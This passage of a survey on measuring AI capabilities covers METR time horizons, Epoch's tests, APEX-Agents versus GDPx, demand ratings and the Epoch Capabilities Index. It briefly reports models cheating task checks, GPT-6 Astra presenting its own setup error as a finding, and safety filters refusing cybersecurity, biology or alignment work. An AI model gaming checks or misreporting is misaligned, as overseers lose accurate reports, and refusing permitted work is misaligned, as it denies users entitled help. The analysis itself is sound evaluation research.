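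Mertens and colleagues' revisions support that choice. In the first version, from April 2026, they had about 17,000 ratings and estimated a doubling time of 3.8 months. By July they had more than three times as many ratings and their estimate had fallen to 2.7 months, although the yearly gain in success had barely changed.

### Projecting the trend

Mertens and colleagues expect that, if the trend continues, the best models will succeed on 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030 at the "just good enough" level, and on 78% to 91% at better-than-average quality. In the April version, they projected 80% to 95% by 2029. They describe the newer figures as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

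That label may not hold, because the study's newest model dates from August 2025 and progress on at least one other suite has since been much faster. In the study, the odds of success on a 90-minute task grew about 1.4-fold a year, while the odds of passing on the Remote Labor Index grew about sevenfold in nine months. Better equipment explains some of the faster growth, and the estimate is noisy because it starts from only six passes. Even so, a trend fitted to short written answers from 2024 and 2025 isn't a safe limit on what agents with tools will do.

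### High marks for work that still fails

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, tested models on work its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of checklist items on average. Yet if an employee had submitted the same work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task.

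One reason is that a deliverable has to meet many requirements. If a task had ten independent requirements and a model met each with a probability of 65%, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. At 82%, it would still meet all ten only 14% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the arithmetic shows how a model can score respectably on a checklist yet finish almost no tasks.

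The items a model misses may also be the important ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A checklist might count this mistake as one or two missed items, even though it makes the experiment's conclusion wrong.

Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work that calls for judgment. When Fable 5.1 was asked to design a graphic, it had many examples of Epoch's style to follow, but it included so much information that the graphic didn't get the point across. One of Epoch's designers, given the same task, produced a clean, simple chart.

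These results come from one small organisation with its own tastes, and people's drafts often need revision too. Removing tasks that models do well also keeps scores down. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The finding that no task meets the standard therefore applies only to the tasks still on the list, not to everything the staff used to do.

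### Why one suite gives 75% and another 12%

APEX-Agents and GDPx both test AI agents on demanding professional work, but their scores are far apart. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives the results for APEX-Agents, and SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* gives those for the other suite. These three models appear on both lists:

| Model | APEX-Agents | GDPx |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5% | 12.0% |
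| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 8.5% |

The first column's margin of error is nearly five points, so the order of its top two could easily be chance. The difference between the columns is far too large to be chance.

APEX-Agents covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Its tasks take an expert about two hours on average, and the files needed are mixed with irrelevant ones. An AI judge checks the answers against a list of facts. When Brand and Burnham reviewed the suite in February 2026, the best score was 30%. Mercor later released version 1.1, which may account for part of the rise in scores since then.

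GDPx, released in November 2026, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields where they expect advanced AI to earn the most money, and left out government, real estate and insurance. They wanted tasks that are hard for current models, and they describe the expertise needed to create tasks that models solve less than 20% of the time. The best score of 12% therefore depends partly on how they chose the tasks, and isn't an estimate of how much professional work AI can do.

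This is clearest in law and finance. Nearly every model scores zero on the GDPx tasks in both fields, while the best models score about 75% on a suite made up mostly of banking and corporate law tasks.

Safety filters also lower the GDPx scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra by sometimes stopping them from working on cybersecurity, biology or alignment tasks. Counting these refusals as failures makes sense for a customer choosing a product, but it underestimates what the underlying models could do without their filters.

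Both makers are commercial. Mercor sells the services of the experts who write such tasks, and SemiAnalysis is a research firm that built GDPx with 14 data companies. Companies that sell training material benefit from showing that models still have much to learn, and from having AI developers treat their tasks as the ones that matter. This is a good reason to check the tasks and the grading before relying on the percentage, though it doesn't make the scores wrong.

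## How is task difficulty measured in human working time?

The gap between APEX-Agents and GDPx shows that a percentage means little unless you know how hard the tasks are. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, avoids this problem by instead reporting a model's time horizon, a length of task measured in human working time.

METR found that human working time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed on software and reasoning tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests this is because AI agents often have the skills and knowledge for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

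### From human times to a horizon

Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and the longest take more than 20 hours.

The people METR hires to do the tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8), while an ordinary average would be five.

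Some tasks have no usable human times, often because nobody succeeded at them, so METR relies on an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the share of tasks with estimated times at 29% in the version they studied.

Each model then attempts every task several times, typically six to eight, and the program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers also look for attempts in which the model tricked the program into passing it. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, to the model's results:

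probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β). When t equals h, it equals one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR chooses the h and β that best fit each model's results.

The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). Two invented models with the same 50% horizon of 16 hours illustrate how much the slope, β, affects the 80% horizon.

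| Human time for the task | Success with slope 0.6 | Success with slope 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 70% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 30% | 20% |

The first model's 80% horizon is about 95 minutes and the second's is four hours. Real models can have slopes as shallow as the first model's. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over an hour, which implies a slope of about 0.6.

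### What a 16-hour horizon means

The hours in a 16-hour horizon measure how long the task takes a person, not how long the model works. On tasks they complete successfully, agents are typically several times faster than people.

A model with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours may consistently succeed at some 16-hour tasks and consistently fail at others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a failed task may therefore just produce another failure.

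A 16-hour time horizon doesn't mean that a model can do all 16-hour jobs, or even half of them. METR's testers come to each task without knowing the project, so METR likens their times to those of a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the code might finish the same work much sooner, so a model that can do 16 hours of a newcomer's work can't necessarily do 16 hours of that employee's.

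The tasks are also tidier than most work because they come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. Most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole.

Horizons also vary between fields. METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. On written office tasks, Mertens and colleagues found that success fell so slowly as tasks got longer that a horizon is little help in predicting which tasks a model can do.

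### How models outgrew the suite

When METR announced the method in March 2025, its data showed that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the month before, had a horizon of 56 minutes. By the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached almost five hours, and the suite had few tasks long enough to test it properly.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, describes a larger suite. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was wrong or models could pass them by cheating.

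| | March 2025 version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time, models since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time, models since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The number of long tasks, which matter most for the newest models, more than doubled, but the number with measured human times fell by one. The other 26, a majority of the long tasks, have only expert estimates of how long they take people.

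The new tasks also changed models' horizons. GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. These changes made progress since 2023 look faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

METR switched to different testing software at the same time. When it ran the original tasks on both versions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes on the old software to 164 on the new, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. Part of these differences is chance, but METR found that o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with the old software.

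METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the larger suite, version 1.1, as "nearly saturated". Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in the blog post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The model's horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, there are few failures left from which to estimate its limit.

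In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks.

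*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), crediting the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which falls between the two recent rates from version 1.1. So the trend seems to have continued on the longer tasks without clearly speeding up.

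In January, Cotra guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, and in March raised the guess to more than 100 hours. The November figure, a working week of about 40 hours, falls between the two guesses but comes from a different set of tasks.

METR also tested models on work whose answers no program can check. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

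One possible reason is that companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which is much easier in coding and mathematics than in choosing a research direction. The evidence comes from only two tasks, both close to METR's own work, so it can't show how far judgment lags in general. But it shows that a model can have a week-long time horizon on checkable tasks and still fall short of people on work that requires judgment.

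Cotra raises a more basic problem, which is that many long projects may be bundles of shorter tasks. Several people can't usefully share the job of fixing one small bug, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. But a team can split a month-long software project, and teams nearly always split work that would take one person years. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, and it's unclear how much of a year-long project would count as a single task under the same rule.

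If projects split this way, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring how long a large team would need, because this may be closer to a task's real difficulty.

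### How much the curve matters

In March 2026, METR published a note on how much its horizons depend on statistical choices. METR had just corrected a mistake that made every curve slightly too shallow, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In the note, METR estimates the size of several other effects.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
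| Drawing a different sample of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Using other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out public tasks | Usually small, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Correcting for errors in human times | Perhaps 30% lower, possibly 0% to 60% |
| Capping human times at eight hours | 10% to 15% lower |

In one experiment in the note, METR edited Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its results strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

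Opus 4.6 got a longer horizon partly because it sometimes failed easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few careless failures there make METR's fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, and version 1.1 has no tasks over 30 hours to pull the far end of the curve down.

Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a small group of machine-learning tasks on which it did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR thinks the scores are probably genuine and that a handful of tasks can change a horizon a lot.

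### Errors in the human times

People's working times vary a lot on the same task. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. A task that typically takes three hours could take one tester an hour and another nine.

These errors skew toward overestimates among the longest tasks, because a task can rank there either by being long or by having its length overestimated. Passing a supposed 20-hour task then counts for more than it should, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

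Failed attempts have the opposite effect. METR uses only the times of people who succeeded, but those who failed would probably have needed longer, so the recorded times are too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a November post on the forum LessWrong, found that taking failures into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. This increase is about as large as METR's rough correction in the other direction, so it's hard to say whether the published figures are too high or too low.

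ErnestScribbler also included the uncertainty about human times in the final results, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. The 14% figure depends on the errors being mostly independent from task to task. If METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by about as much as people normally differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

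### Minutes that add little difficulty

A time horizon is most useful if tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer for people. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether they do, using results from 26 models on the 228 tasks of version 1.1. They replaced METR's straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve.

The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a three-minute one, while a five-hour task was much more difficult than a 30-minute one. Both steps are the same size on METR's chart because each is a tenfold increase in human working time.

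This mostly affects models from around the time of GPT-4. A model whose horizon rose from four minutes to 15 may have improved only slightly, because the tasks it newly solved were about as hard as the ones it could already do. Nguyen and Fithian's horizons for some of these models fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. On all 12 measures they used, their curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models, so this criticism barely changes recent horizons.

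Nguyen and Fithian also estimated a general ability score for each model using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Once rescaled, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of how models' software ability has grown, even where its labels in minutes and hours are a little misleading.

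They doubt that anyone can easily extend the method past about 30 hours. If someone does, there's no particular reason to expect difficulty to keep rising in a straight line. If difficulty barely rose over a second stretch, say between 40 and 400 hours, horizons would rise sharply without much improvement in the models.

### Comparison with companies' own work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released on how AI performs in their own research work. He finds that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure at 80% success, and 41 times as long as Google's. He estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI's 80% horizon is about 12 minutes.

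The larger numbers are predictions of what METR would have found, based on models' scores on an index of other benchmarks. The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that a model would fail at any length, for instance because the request leaves out something it needs. If 15% of real tasks were like this, the invented model with a slope of 0.6 would have a 50% horizon of about nine hours instead of 16, but its 80% horizon would drop from 95 minutes to about nine minutes. A modest number of such tasks could therefore explain a large part of Naam's gap.

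Even so, people at work make hopeless requests, and an employer has to deal with them. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's extrapolated trend. Four months is short, but the slower growth is a reason not to assume that progress on messy work keeps pace with progress on METR's tasks.

### The trend and the individual figure

The doubling time is more robust than any single horizon. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, it changed by less than 10% under every variation, because most errors in human times affect all the models in a similar way. Suppose three models released four months apart have horizons of one, two and four hours. If each horizon should be 2.3 times as long, the correct values are 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, which still double every four months.

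An error in only the newest model's horizon changes the trend slightly. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and Opus 4.6's was 12 hours in February 2026, which is about 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.6 months. If Opus 4.6's horizon were 30% shorter, there would be half a doubling fewer, and the doubling time would rise to 4.9 months.

The trend is more vulnerable to errors that grow with task length. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, but couldn't test this without more data. If stronger testers made the four-hour tasks in the three-model example look half as long as they should, the last horizon would really be eight hours, and the doubling time would be 2.7 months instead of four.

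The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend. Version 1.1 shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, a larger change than any of ErnestScribbler's variations produced, and METR chose both sets of tasks. The trend is therefore fairly reliable for software tasks like METR's, but much less so for other work.

A 2.3-fold error in a model's time horizon matters less for forecasting than for deciding whether to give the model a particular task. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the error shifts a forecast by only about four months. But it would be much more serious for a manager considering a ten-hour task, because a model with a reported horizon of ten hours could have a true horizon of anywhere from about four to 23 hours.

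## Can tasks be rated by what they demand, whatever the model?

Two tasks that each take a person ten hours can require different abilities, such as legal knowledge for one and spatial reasoning for the other, so a task's length doesn't explain why a model might fail at it. Some researchers therefore rate each task by its demands, meaning the kinds and amounts of ability it requires. They then measure a model's abilities on the same scales and compare the two to predict whether the model will succeed.

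The task ratings should therefore outlast any one model. When a new model appears, researchers would only have to test it, without re-rating thousands of tasks.

### Rating the demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) worked out this idea for text-based tasks in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote rubrics for 18 demands. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning and identifying relevant information, and five are areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The other two are atypicality, which is how unusual a task is, and volume, which is based on how long a competent person would need. They also recorded each task's "unguessability", or how hard its answer is to guess, which is 75% for a four-option multiple-choice question.

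Each demand has levels from 0 (none) to 5+, and the rubric gives three example questions for every level. In the Sally-Anne test from psychology, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The test-taker must say where Sally will look for the marble. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

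A tax return can be rated the same way. This table uses invented numbers to compare two versions of the task with one model's abilities.

| Demand | Return with all the facts | Return with a client to interview | Model's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied knowledge, including law and business | 3 | 3 | 4.1 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Understanding other minds | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |

The model has enough ability on all three scales if it starts with all the facts, but if it has to interview the client, it will probably struggle to work out what the client has forgotten to mention. The comparison therefore suggests both whether the model would fail and why.

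A long tax return can be hard even if every line is easy. Ten simple sums need no more mathematical ability than one, but they give a model ten chances to make a mistake. Zhou and colleagues rate this source of difficulty separately, as "volume", so that a model's careless mistakes on long tasks don't make it look bad at mathematics.

### GPT-4o as the rater

Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 questions from 20 existing suites and had GPT-4o rate every question on all 18 demands. Five people rated a sample to check GPT-4o's ratings. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good. The five then settled on a consensus rating for each question.

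GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86. Zhou and colleagues call this figure an agreement index in one place and a rank correlation in another. The difference matters because a rank correlation would stay high even if GPT-4o rated everything a level too high. They also point out that people's ratings aren't ground truth either, so a better test is whether GPT-4o's ratings help predict what models get right.

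The ratings also help to show what existing suites measure. One set of civil service exam questions, meant to test logical reasoning, makes considerable demands on most of the other abilities too, so a model could do badly on it without being bad at logic.

### From results to an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues ran a model on all the questions, then measured its ability on each demand separately. For natural science knowledge, for example, they kept only the questions on which no other demand had a higher level. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of these questions the model got right at each level. The model's ability is the level at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

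Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 for natural science knowledge and got 62% of the relevant questions right. If someone added hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions, this percentage would drop below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level wouldn't change.

The profiles of 15 models showed that larger models mostly had more knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step were better at logic and mathematics. The reasoning models also did better at understanding other minds, although only about 300 questions tested this.

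The abilities of the strongest models are less certain. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, and the best models often succeeded even at level 5, so their curves had not fallen to 50%. To bring the curves down, Zhou and colleagues added an artificial point at level 20, where they assumed no success, and gave it half the total weight. An ability above 5 therefore depends partly on that assumption. Although the scales have no upper limit, o1 was already close to the highest ability the questions could measure.

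### Predicting success on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested the ratings by training a small statistical model for each AI model. It used a question's 18 demand levels and unguessability to predict whether the AI model would answer correctly. They compared it with two predictors that used the question's text instead. One used a numerical summary of the words, and the other was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that they fine-tuned to make the same prediction.

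The table gives the average AUC, which here is the probability that a question the AI model got right had a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Summary of words | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions of familiar kinds | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Unfamiliar kinds of task | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |

On familiar kinds of question, the demand ratings only matched the fine-tuned model, but training was much faster. Once the questions had been rated, it took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics chip for the fine-tuned model. The demand ratings also gave more accurate probabilities. On unfamiliar tasks, their probabilities were off by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 7.5 for the fine-tuned model.

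When Zhou and colleagues held out entire suites, the AUC for the demand ratings fell from 0.84 to 0.75, and the other two predictors did much worse. This is the most relevant result for rating O\*NET tasks, because a day's work differs from an exam question far more than one exam differs from another. The drop also suggests that two questions with the same ratings can differ in difficulty if they come from different suites. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to gaps in their data, since 20 suites can't cover every combination of demands. That may be the main reason, but the 18 scales may also leave out something that makes tasks hard.

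The study has since appeared in *Nature*, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*. ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") is the rated set of questions.

### Working out difficulty from results

Item response theory, which Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's results, makes it possible to estimate a task's difficulty without reading the task. Researchers look at who succeeds at it. A common version uses this formula:

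P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- P is the probability that a particular test-taker succeeds at a particular task.
- θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability.
- b is the task's difficulty, which is the ability that gives a 50% chance of success.
- a is the slope, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

When a model's ability is one unit above a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 73% if the curve's slope is 1 and 88% if the slope is 2. METR's time-horizon curve has the same shape but uses the logarithm of human working time in place of difficulty.

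A computer program estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the results. A task counts as hard if strong models fail it, and a model counts as strong if it succeeds at hard tasks. Each estimate therefore depends on the others, much as a chess player's rating depends on the ratings of their opponents. Adding ten to every ability and difficulty would leave every prediction unchanged, so the results determine only the differences, and researchers have to choose the scale's zero point and the size of its unit.

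The same formula can compare models that have never been run on the same suite. Suppose model A scores 50% on one suite and model B scores 88%. On a harder suite, model B scores 50% and model C scores 73%. If both suites have a slope of 1, B is two units above A, and C is one unit above B. Model C, which has not been run on the easier suite, should therefore score about 95% on it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

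*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used this method to put 179 models and 38 suites on one scale. It used only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, but enough models had scores on several suites to connect the suites. It treated each suite as a single item, with a model's average score in place of P.

Their work is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI updates as new results arrive. Epoch AI's *Overview* currently counts 41 suites. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two.

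Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a suite of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a suite of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates models well when their ability is near its difficulty, but scores soon approach 100% as models improve. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports an ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. The formula gives expected ARC-AGI scores of about 99% and 98%, too close to tell the two models apart. ECI can still separate them because it includes harder benchmarks.

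The longer range makes it easier to follow progress over several years. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' scores had risen at a roughly steady rate, even though the method does not use release dates. The scores also predicted METR's time horizons fairly well, accounting for 85% of the variation in the logarithms of those horizons.

Other scales of this kind rank models similarly. *Messier* (2026) used results from individual tasks and gave every task the same slope, and its ranking of 74 models was broadly in line with Epoch's. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) placed 733 model versions on a scale based on results from Artificial Analysis. The scale's rank correlations with that firm's own index were between 0.91 and 0.99. The index combines many of the same test results, which makes the close agreement less impressive, but it still shows that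 the ranking doesn't depend much on the formula.

### What a single number leaves out

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. Their scale predicted scores that were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a software suite and too high for several Claude models on a suite that uses images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

Epoch AI therefore also publishes separate scores for particular fields. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 170 for mathematics, which means it does as well on mathematics suites as expected of a model with a general score of 170. In software engineering it scores 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Someone who chose a model for programming using only the general index would choose the wrong one.

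A high score on the scale also doesn't show that a model can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the two models with the highest ECI scores still fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees, as their predecessors had.

### Does the scale itself move?

The ADeLe Team, which developed the demand ratings, objects that ECI scores depend on which other models and suites are in the data. Epoch AI confirms that a model's score may shift slightly when new results arrive, even if nobody has tested that model again. An ADeLe profile uses only the model's own results, so adding another model can't change it.

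The same problem affects attempts to infer models' underlying abilities from their test results. The ADeLe Team cite one study that found three abilities, another that found one and a third that found two. One explanation is that these methods rely on differences between models, so they won't identify something as a separate ability if every model in the data can do it, or if none can.

Changes in method can move scores too. In 2026 Epoch adopted a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, according to Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026). The new model can't handle scores of exactly 100%, so Epoch counts them as 99.9%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, November 2026) points out that this choice affects the results. By the formula, an ARC-AGI score of 99.9% corresponds to an ECI of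 about 178, while 99% corresponds to about 167. A model's ECI also depends on its other scores, so the effect on the published index should be much smaller than 11 points.

Researchers can stop most of this movement by holding the difficulties fixed once they have estimated them. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes doing this for the mathematics and software scores and refitting only the model's ability. But the difficulties of new suites are poor candidates for this, because few models have done well on those suites. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest suites were probably too high.

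The bigger limitation for rating occupations is that item response theory estimates a task's difficulty from models' results on it, and nobody has run models on most O\*NET tasks. A rater, by contrast, can judge the demands of a task that no model has tried.

### Rating lasting features of work

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applied a similar idea to the roughly 19,000 O\*NET tasks. Instead of asking what current AI can do, Schaal had language models rate each task from 0 to 2 on four features that might make it easy or hard to automate in general:

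- Performance variance is how much people differ in how well they do the task. Nearly everyone can walk and pick things up, perhaps because evolution has had so long to refine these skills, yet machines find them hard. People differ much more in mathematics, which machines find easier.
- Tacit knowledge is know-how that people can't easily put into words.
- Data abundance is how much digital material exists for training AI on the task.
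- The algorithmic gap is how much better suited the human brain is to the task than a neural network.

Schaal averaged the four ratings, then averaged the results from three models. Management, science and technology jobs were rated the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction jobs the least. Correlations between the three models' scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores differed most from the others, partly because it gave high scores to jobs ranging from pharmacy technician to forest technician, apparently based on the job title.

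The index correlates at 0.72 with the 2023 exposure scores but is negatively related to three indices that predate modern language models, by Frey and Osborne, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and Felten and colleagues. Schaal also found that indices generally agree less the further apart they were published, and concludes that indices based on current capabilities soon go out of date.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. The negative relationships appear in a regression that holds the other indices fixed, so they don't necessarily mean that the indices rank occupations in opposite orders. The older indices also covered different technologies, including robots, so they would have differed from a language-model index even if someone had produced both on the same day.

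Some of the four features probably won't last, either. Companies can collect data on a task that had none, and better algorithms can narrow the gap with the brain. Performance variance and tacit knowledge should change more slowly, because they depend more on people than on AI. But the paper is inconsistent about whether tacit knowledge goes with higher or lower wages, so it's hard to know how to interpret those ratings. The correlation of 0.72 could also mean that the raters relied on what they knew about current AI, despite the instructions. Schaal says the index's stability remains to be seen, and testing it would require repeating the ratings with later models.

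### What could still make demand ratings go out of date

Changing the rater would change the scale. Zhou and colleagues hope that newer models will rate demands better than GPT-4o did. But if a newer model rates tasks half a level higher, a new task that GPT-4o would have put at level 4 becomes level 4.5, and a model with an ability of 4.3 now seems likely to fail it. Researchers could avoid this by having the new rater rate all 16,108 questions again, then recalculating the abilities from the recorded answers, without running the old models again.

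New kinds of AI may also need new scales. The 18 demands cover only text, and Zhou and colleagues left out abilities such as auditory processing. Few of their questions test spatial reasoning or social understanding, and hardly any involve acting over many steps, as an AI agent does. A missing scale doesn't make the other ratings wrong, but predictions would be unreliable until someone added it and rated every task on it. The ADeLe Team acknowledge that AI has advanced a great deal since their first version and have asked other researchers to help develop new scales. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the existing scales in research on propensities, meaning how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do.

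Tools are a harder problem because they can take over part of a task. In tests by Han and colleagues, GPT-6 wrote a program to calculate tax returns. The returns required the same arithmetic as before, but the program did it instead of the model.

One solution is to treat the model and its tools as a single system, so that adding a tool raises the system's ability and leaves the task's demands unchanged. This works fairly well for arithmetic, because a program can do almost any calculation, but less well for knowledge. A web search can find an obscure tax rule but not how a particular client keeps records, even if a rater gave both the same level. The level would then predict success less accurately than for a model without a search tool, and researchers might have to split the scale into knowledge that a system can look up and knowledge it can't.

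## How do ratings made for one model generation go out of date?

Exposure labels go out of date sooner than demand ratings because each label depends on both the task and a particular AI system. The 2023 label of E2 for preparing a tax return may still be correct for a 2023 model, but it is unreliable for answering questions about AI in 2026.

A rating can go out of date in several ways. Models gain abilities, and tools that used to count as extra become standard. Researchers change the reference system in the rubric, and the US Department of Labor changes the tasks. These changes affect scores differently, so it matters which one has occurred.

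### New abilities and standard tools

The 2023 rubric set a limit of 2,000 words on input. Later models can take in far more, so summarising a long document has moved from E2 to E1. Looking things up on the web or in a firm's files has also moved to E1, because many AI products now include the search tools that someone would have had to add in 2023.

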